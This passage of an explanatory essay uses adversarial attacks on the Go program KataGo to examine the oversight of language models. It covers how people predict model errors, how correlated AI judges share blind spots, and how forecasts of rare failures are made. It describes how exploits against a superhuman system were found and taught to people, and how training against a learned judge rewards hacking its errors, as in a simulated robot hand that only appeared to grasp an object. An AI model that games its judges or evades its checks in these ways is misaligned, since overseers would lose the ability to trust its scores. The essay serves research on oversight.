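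Michael Dennis provided the first clue by thinking about what a program might find difficult. He made the position with separate columns of stones by hand, without any training or trial games. Black can win by following a simple rule, but must follow it without a lapse over many moves, and Wang and colleagues think this is why KataGo so often failed. The position did not involve the ring weakness, but it gave the researchers reason to believe that a very strong program could fail at something easy, and so to look for failures that an opponent could cause.

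Training an adversary then revealed the weaknesses. The adversary received a reward for winning and played against KataGo until it found a strategy that worked. The training included no instructions about rings or passing.

A much cruder search for weaknesses would have exposed the passing flaw. Wang and colleagues tested an older KataGo network, playing without tree search, against a program that chose legal moves at random and passed whenever passing would win. The network lost every game. Few people would think of testing a strong Go program against random moves, but the test is easy to run. The same kind of opponent almost never won after the researchers patched KataGo's passing, so finding the ring weakness required a more capable search.

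The easy flaw also hid the harder one. As long as the adversary could win by passing, its training did not push it to learn anything else, and the ring attack emerged only after a patch and a second round of training. A single round of adversarial testing would have given an accurate but very incomplete account of KataGo's weaknesses. Wu's comments on *Beyond the Board* imply that even the second round missed many flaws in how KataGo handles rings.

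Pelrine then read through the adversary's games and worked out its strategy, and Wu gave ring positions to other programs. Once they knew what to look for, simple checks became informative. For example, changing one stone to break a ring reveals an inconsistency in the network's estimates. The tester doesn't need to know the correct estimate, only that it should be nearly the same for both positions. Someone could have run that test at any time since 2019, but only someone who already suspected rings would have known which stone to change.

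### Recognising a mistake and knowing when to look

An amateur who sees a threatened ring can nearly always save it. Tseng and colleagues built a standard of robustness around failures like this, which an ordinary person could avoid. They call a program human-robust in a given environment if no all-knowing observer could improve its results by handing some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill who doesn't know what will happen next. The improvement counts only if the person does substantially better than the program, consistently and on purpose.

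Each condition rules something out:

- "Ordinary skill" comes from patent law, where it means the normal knowledge of a field without any special genius. A stricter version of the standard could use a professional or a world champion.
- The person must do better consistently, because a lucky guess can rescue almost any position.
- The person must also do better on purpose. Beginners often capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but sometimes removes stones that an attacker needed. They would lose this accidental protection as they improved. (KataGo's tiny early network seems to have had protection of this sort against the cyclic adversary.)
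- In Go, a substantially better result means a win instead of a loss. Tseng and colleagues considered a stricter rule, under which the person's moves couldn't improve the final score by more than about five points, but the programs failed even the easier test.

The environment is the set of opponents the program might face. It has to exclude some absurd ones, such as an immensely strong opponent that resigns as soon as it detects a human, because any person would do better than any program against it.

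This standard is much less strict than exploitability. A program that loses to a far stronger program can still be human-robust, since an ordinary player would lose as well. It fails only if a person could have succeeded in its place. The definition also applies outside Go. Tseng and colleagues think an image classifier probably fails the standard if tiny changes to a photograph can fool it, because people seem largely unaffected by such changes, though researchers are still studying this.

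The all-knowing observer's only job is to choose when the person takes over. Tseng and colleagues included it because the alternatives don't work. If people chose the moment themselves, they would have to either foresee the program's failures or play better than it throughout, which is impossible against a superhuman program. If they chose with hindsight, they would also know how the bad move turned out, which would make the test too easy.

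A real overseer has no such observer to help. In the gift-attack game that *Adversarial policies in Go* describes, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is soon close to 100%, and little looks suspicious for the first hundred moves. The adversary begins placing stones inside KataGo's territory around moves 117 and 127, but with correct play KataGo would eventually capture them. An amateur could easily have avoided the disastrous gift that KataGo eventually makes, but they would first have had to watch more than a hundred moves with little reason to think that KataGo needed help.

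Many of KataGo's moves will look wrong to an amateur overseer, but almost all of those moves will be right. Overruling KataGo each time would reduce its play from superhuman to amateur level. An overseer who learned from experience to defer to it would also defer when it was about to lose a ring of stones. The overseer would then judge the position better than KataGo, but would have good reason to distrust their own judgement.

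A specific warning sign helps only partly. Suppose that a ring is in real danger in 0.1% of ordinary games, and that an alarm goes off in 95% of those games and in 5% of all others. A million games would produce 950 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in fifty would be real. Against an opponent who attacks rings in every game, nearly every alarm would be real. The alarm is much more useful to an overseer who has some idea who the opponent is.

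An overseer who knows about rings can ignore most of the game and just check whether any large group of KataGo's stones forms a loop that the opponent is surrounding. Most amateurs could do this. But the knowledge about rings came from the adversary, and it would not have helped anyone notice the gift attack.

### Does an attacker need a million games?

The cyclic adversary trained on about a million games against KataGo. One could object that a failure this hard to find matters only if an attacker can make a similar number of attempts, which most systems don't allow. A company can limit how often each user queries its model, and a human opponent in a tournament gets one game.

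The objection is right about the first discovery. As far as anyone knows, people who were free to try anything did not find the ring attack in years of play. The objection is also right that the flaw does little harm in Go when nobody is attacking, because threatened rings are rare.

But the adversary needed its million games only once, to discover the attack, because it started with random moves and had to find a plan by trial and error. A person only needs to learn the plan, which takes a few sentences to explain. Pelrine learned it from the adversary's game records, without playing many practice games or having access to his opponents' networks. Others have since used the attack against several programs, and Gleave and colleagues link to a video that teaches it. Limiting the number of attempts would not have protected JBXKata005, which Pelrine beat almost every time, and it does little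 to protect a closed program if an attacker can practise on a similar open one.

The objection also depends on the assumption that only an attacker can make a trigger common. Gleave and colleagues point out that people inevitably use an AI system in conditions that differ from those of its training. A situation that was rare in training may be routine for some users, who would then run into the failure by accident. There is no known example of this with rings in Go, and it seems unlikely because people rarely play in a way that creates them.

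Some attacks are much harder for people to copy than others. Pelrine found one of the later ring attacks very hard to reproduce, and he managed the gift attack only when KataGo played without search. To exploit such flaws, an attacker may still need a trained program to choose the moves. An overseer who knows only that a flaw took a million games to find can't tell whether a person could learn to exploit it by studying the game records for an afternoon or would need a computer.

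## Whether people or AI judges can foresee where a capable model fails

An overseer can't tell from KataGo's rating which positions it misjudges. Overseers of general-purpose language models have the same problem across a much wider range of work, much of which has no agreed final score. Researchers have measured how well people can predict these models' errors and how well other AI systems can catch them.

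### An uneven profile in late 2026

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics before its release. It also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it so that a computer can check every step. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2 and five other models on the group's own work, and that none met its standard for an employee.

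Percentages from different tests aren't on a common scale. A model that scores 80% on an exam and 40% on a set of work projects isn't twice as good at exams, because the first score is the share of correct answers and the second is the share of acceptable projects. Each score also depends on what the test designers included. Dropping the easiest tenth of the exam questions would lower the exam score without any change in the model.

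Even results on the same test can be hard to compare. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that an earlier version, Claude Fable 5, scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions from many academic fields, although it refused to answer 9% of the questions. Its standing in independent tests dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures instead of letting an older model answer the refused questions.

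A single run can also hide a model's failures. *Beyond accuracy* describes a trial in which twelve models each attempted a medical assessment task three times. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed outright on at least one run.

Elo ratings can put all Go players on one scale because they all play the same game. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index that serves a similar purpose for language models. But the index's top two models were among the six that fell short on Epoch's own work.

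### What people expect a model to get right

People often decide what to use a model for after seeing only a few of its answers, from which they infer how it will do on other questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this inference the human generalization function and shows that it can make a better model less useful.

Suppose model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. Users who understand A give it only arithmetic, so all its answers are correct. Users who see B solve multivariable problems may trust it with all three subjects. If they use it equally often for each, a third of its answers will be wrong, even though B can do everything that A can.

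To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey with questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers trained a program to select pairs that would probably lead to one. They collected 18,972 examples.

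The revisions followed a pattern. After training on these examples, BERT, a small language model from 2018, predicted fairly well which pairs would change people's estimates. The researchers then let BERT stand in for the participants and compared its estimates with the actual answers of eight models. They scored each estimate as

$$y\,b+\alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here $b$ is the estimated chance of a correct answer, $y$ is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and $\alpha$ is the weight on wrong answers. A user with this weight relies on the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, so a user with $\alpha=1$ needs 50% confidence and one with $\alpha=99$ needs 99%. The researchers rescaled the average so that perfect foresight scores 1. The table shows five of the eight models.

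| Model | User needs 50% confidence | User needs 90% | User needs 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7 billion) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 did best for users who accept even odds and worst for users who need near-certainty. Vafa and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can do worse when mistakes are costly, because people expect too much of it. The ranking in the last column is weak evidence for this, because all eight scores lie within 0.013 of each other and come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions.

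The low level of those scores is more striking. At $\alpha=99$, wrong answers dominate the average, so a score of about 0.38 means that people would have given the model a little over a 60% chance of answering correctly on questions it then got wrong. This was true of all eight models, strong and weak. However, the participants had only one earlier answer to go on, which is very little.

One reason for such mistakes is that people expect a model's abilities to be correlated, as a person's are. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found in laboratory experiments that people treat an AI's success on a task humans find hard, or its failure on one they find easy, as strong evidence of its overall ability. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary. But a model may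 define a concept correctly and then fail to recognise examples of it, a pattern that *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls "potemkin understanding".

The same habit leads people to both overestimate and underestimate KataGo. Any human who played at its level would notice a threatened ring, so people who know its rating may expect KataGo to notice one too. Someone who first saw it lose a ring might wrongly conclude that it was a poor player.

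How hard people find a question is still some guide to whether a model will get it wrong. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared several families of language models and found that the models did better on questions people find easy. But they found no level of difficulty at which users could safely stop checking the answers. Older models often avoided questions they could not answer, while newer ones more often gave plausible wrong answers. Human supervisors frequently missed errors on difficult questions.

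Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from models new in 2024, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that the problem persisted, but not how common it was. Unlike KataGo's failures, these can occur in ordinary use, without anyone trying to cause them.

People do adjust how much they rely on AI when it fails often enough for them to notice. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues gave 577 people an AI tool for making diagrams and introduced errors into 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. People who saw more errors used the tool less. An overseer watching KataGo's ordinary games would have seen almost none of the errors that simple strategies exploit, and so would have had no reason to rely on it less.

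Language models also change quickly. A developer may replace a version just as users have learned where it fails, whereas each KataGo network stayed the same throughout the attacks on it. No one seems to have published a repeat of the survey by Vafa and colleagues with the models of 2026, so its exact numbers describe only older models. People who now use language models every day may predict their errors better. However, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) still treats finding where a model is reliable as a central problem for users, because a model that is good on average can be hard to use productively if they can't tell where it fails.

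### Whether models can predict their own failures

A model might be able to predict its own errors even when users can't. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Most did better than chance, giving higher probabilities to tasks they went on to complete. But all were overconfident, and several of the leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would complete, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve.

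The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding* reports that models predicted their own failures only slightly better than chance.

KataGo's estimates of its winning chances have the same weakness to a greater degree, often staying above 99% until just before it loses a ring. Barkan and colleagues found that some language models became less overconfident after seeing records of their earlier failures, and then made better decisions about which tasks to attempt. A fixed KataGo network can't adjust in this way.

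An outside predictor may foresee a model's failures better than the model itself can. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates how much each question demands of several general abilities. A separate program then uses these ratings to predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly, even if the question comes from a benchmark the program has not seen. A forecast for each question is more useful than an average score.

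This method should work best where failures depend on demands that someone has thought to rate. The one-stone comparisons in Go are a hard case because two positions that differ by one stone can make the same demands on a human player, yet KataGo judges one correctly and the other badly.

### Judges with the same blind spots

People can't read millions of answers, so developers often use one language model to judge another. This helps only if the two models get different questions wrong.

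*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two large collections of multiple-choice results. The first covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the second, which covered 349 models and questions with usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of more accurate models from different companies.

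An invented example shows how this distorts a judge's marks. A judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks another model's answer as right whenever it matches the judge's own. The other model answers 60 correctly, all among the judge's 80. On 12 of the 20 questions that both get wrong, they give the same answer, so the judge awards 72 points instead of 60. A perfect model would get only 80, because the judge would mark it wrong on the 20 questions the judge got wrong.

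Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. The underrating matters most when a judge oversees a model better than itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models will agree often even if their errors are unrelated, because both are usually right. The measure is

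$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed rate of agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the rate expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy. If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, unrelated errors would give

$$c_{\text{exp}}=0.8\times0.8+\frac{0.2\times0.2}{3}\approx0.65$$

If they actually agree 83% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 0.5. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models give to each option instead of just their final choices.)

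The researchers had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. After the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

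Across 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike. If this continues, AI judges will become less independent of the models they evaluate just as people come to rely on these judges more.

Some of this agreement may have ordinary causes. A few wrong options are tempting to anyone, so the agreement expected from random choice is too low a baseline. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and when a key is wrong, good models that agree on the right answer appear to share an error. As models improve and make fewer real errors, such questions would make up a larger share of the apparent ones. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations and rely on multiple-choice questions.

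Studies from 2026 found the same problem in newer judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested six leading models as judges of which of two answers was better. Judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as judges within Google's Gemini family. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that $n$ equally correlated ones are worth:

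$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Six judges with a correlation $\rho$ of 0.42 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges, which matches the figure in the paper. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this number above $1/\rho$, or about 2.4.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families was worth about two independent judges. The judges decided how pairs of short texts were related, and each item had 100 human labels. Adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference. Using another kind of AI system may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the specialised judging models it tested.

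The Go programs had a stronger version of this problem. Separate teams built KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, yet all three misjudge rings. A correlation of 0.42 is much weaker, so a second language model still catches many of the first one's errors. A language-model judge can also do things that a second Go program couldn't, such as run the code it is assessing or look up a source. Checking an answer may be easier than producing one, and a judge that can check properly doesn't need to know the answer in advance.

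Adding weaker judges to a panel can help if they make different errors. When *Agreement Overstates Evidence* added five less accurate open-weight models to its six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. An amateur would be a similar addition to a panel of superhuman Go programs. The amateur would be wrong about most positions where the programs disagreed with them, but right about rings.

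### When a model trains against its judge

The judges in these studies only marked finished models, but developers also use judges during training. People rate a sample of answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the main model trains to get high scores from this second model, which acts as the judge. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers who beat KataGo, argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that this puts the main model in the position of the Go adversary and the judge in the position of KataGo.

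The judge's score for an answer can be written as

$$s=q+e$$

where $q$ is the answer's real quality and $e$ is the judge's error. Training rewards anything that raises $s$. If some odd kind of answer has a large positive $e$, training will tend to find it and produce more of it, just as the adversary's training found rings. No person needs to attack the judge, and the model doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone. The adversary started with random moves and had no idea what a ring was.

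There is evidence for this outside Go. According to Gleave, AI judges trained on human ratings still gave high scores to gibberish, so developers had to keep the main model from moving too far towards such text. Human judges have similar weaknesses. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to fool its human judges by only appearing to grasp an object.

Unlike KataGo and its adversary, the main model and the judge are not opponents. KataGo's loss is always the adversary's gain, whereas a language model can raise its score by giving better answers, which is what the developers want. But the difference is smaller than it seems. The adversary could also have won by playing better Go than KataGo, but training found the ring attack first because it was easier. Much depends on whether a language model can raise its score more easily by improving its answers or by exploiting the judge's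 errors, and this will vary between tasks.

One reply to Gleave's argument is that developers can limit how hard the main model optimises the score. A common method is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[s(x)]-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage, and $D$ measures how far the distribution of answers has moved. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point.

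A limit helps because a larger search is more likely to find the judge's rare errors. Suppose one answer in a million gets an extremely high score because the judge makes an error. A process that picks the best of 1,000 answers will choose such an answer about 0.1% of the time, while one that picks the best of ten million will almost always choose one. But a strict limit also restricts real improvement, and developers don't know in advance how rare the judge's worst errors are. In KataGo's case, the pass attack took about 20 GPU-days to train and the cyclic attack more than 2,200, so a limit that prevented the cyclic attack could still have allowed the pass attack.

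Another reply is that developers can update the judge, whereas KataGo's network stayed fixed during each attack. If the main model starts to exploit an error, people can correct the judge's ratings and continue training. The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go partly support this, since stopping a known attack took far less computing than finding a new one. But a new attack still beat the last network in the series.

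Gleave suggests returning the main model to an earlier state from time to time and retraining it with the latest version of the judge. The judge then only has to avoid being fooled the same way twice. If the retrained model behaves very differently from the original, that may also reveal something the old judge overrated. The equivalent in Go would be to let the defender adapt last.

Human spot checks are the third reply, and they should work better here than they would have in ordinary Go games. Threatened rings are so rare in such games that a random sample might contain none. Once training has found an error in the judge, however, the main model may exploit it in a large share of its answers. If it does so in 30% of them, a random sample of ten will include at least one with a probability of 97%:

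$$1-0.7^{10}\approx0.97$$

The reviewer then has to recognise the problem. In Go this would be easy, because the ring is captured and the program loses. A persuasive but wrong legal analysis may never produce such a clear result, and Zhou and colleagues found that people often missed errors on hard questions. Spot checks therefore work best on tasks where the correct answer eventually becomes known or a reviewer can check each step, and worst where people needed an AI judge because they could not assess the work themselves.

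Gleave also recommends using several independent checks of different kinds, so that one can catch a failure that another misses. This is difficult with AI judges because, as the results on correlated judges show, models from different companies are not very independent. Some checks don't rely on a learned judge, though. A mathematical proof that passes a proof checker is correct however it was found, and the checker has no learned errors for training to exploit, but the statement proved may not be the one people wanted.

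Gleave acknowledges that much of this was already known as reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The Go results add an example in which the exploited system was superhuman. They weaken the hope that judges will stop making exploitable errors once they are good enough at their task.

### Forecasting rare failures

Before releasing a model, developers can also try to estimate how often rare failures will occur. Tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model receives billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict failures that a small test doesn't show.

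A model can respond differently each time it receives the same query, so a query that once produced a safe response may still produce a harmful one, say, once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call the probability of a harmful response the query's elicitation probability. Estimating it gives far more information than a single response does, because it shows how close each query came to causing a failure.

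Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. For large $n$, the researchers found that it roughly follows

$$-\log Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-c}$$

with constants $C$ and $c$ that they estimate from the ten riskiest queries in the test. They then extend the curve to larger numbers of queries. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows of this invented example.

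| One query in | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | test |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | test |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | forecast |

In the second row, the base-10 logarithm of the probability moves a third of the way to zero, from −6 to −4, and the forecast assumes it will move a third of the remaining way with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. No query in the test came close to causing regular failures, but the riskiest of 100,000 would probably cause a failure about once in 60 attempts.

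The researchers tested the method on automatically generated requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes and models they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% of the time for a simpler statistical method. They also used the method to predict how often different instructions would lead a model to choose options such as seeking power in multiple-choice questions.

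These are good results for a hard problem, but they depend on three assumptions. The test queries must come from the same distribution as the real ones, users must not adapt their queries to the model's responses, and the riskiest queries must keep following the same curve as the number of queries grows. Jones and colleagues checked the last assumption for at most a thousandfold increase, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase.

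The Go adversary violates the assumption about users because it learned to create rings of stones that rarely appear in ordinary games. Jones and colleagues note that real attackers may adapt similarly.

A tester must also decide in advance which behaviour to count. Nobody in 2022 would have thought to count captured rings of stones. Testers could still have counted the games KataGo lost after estimating that it was almost certain to win, because Go has a definite result. For open-ended tasks, testers would need a judge to identify failures, and a forecast would leave out any failures the judge missed.

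Frequent retraining hinders this method less than it hinders people relying on experience, because developers can repeat a small test on each new version. Jones and colleagues compare the method with searching directly for inputs that cause failures, as the Go researchers did. A direct search can find failures too rare to matter in use, and it can miss others because it covers the wrong inputs or gets stuck, as the first Go adversary did on the pass attack.
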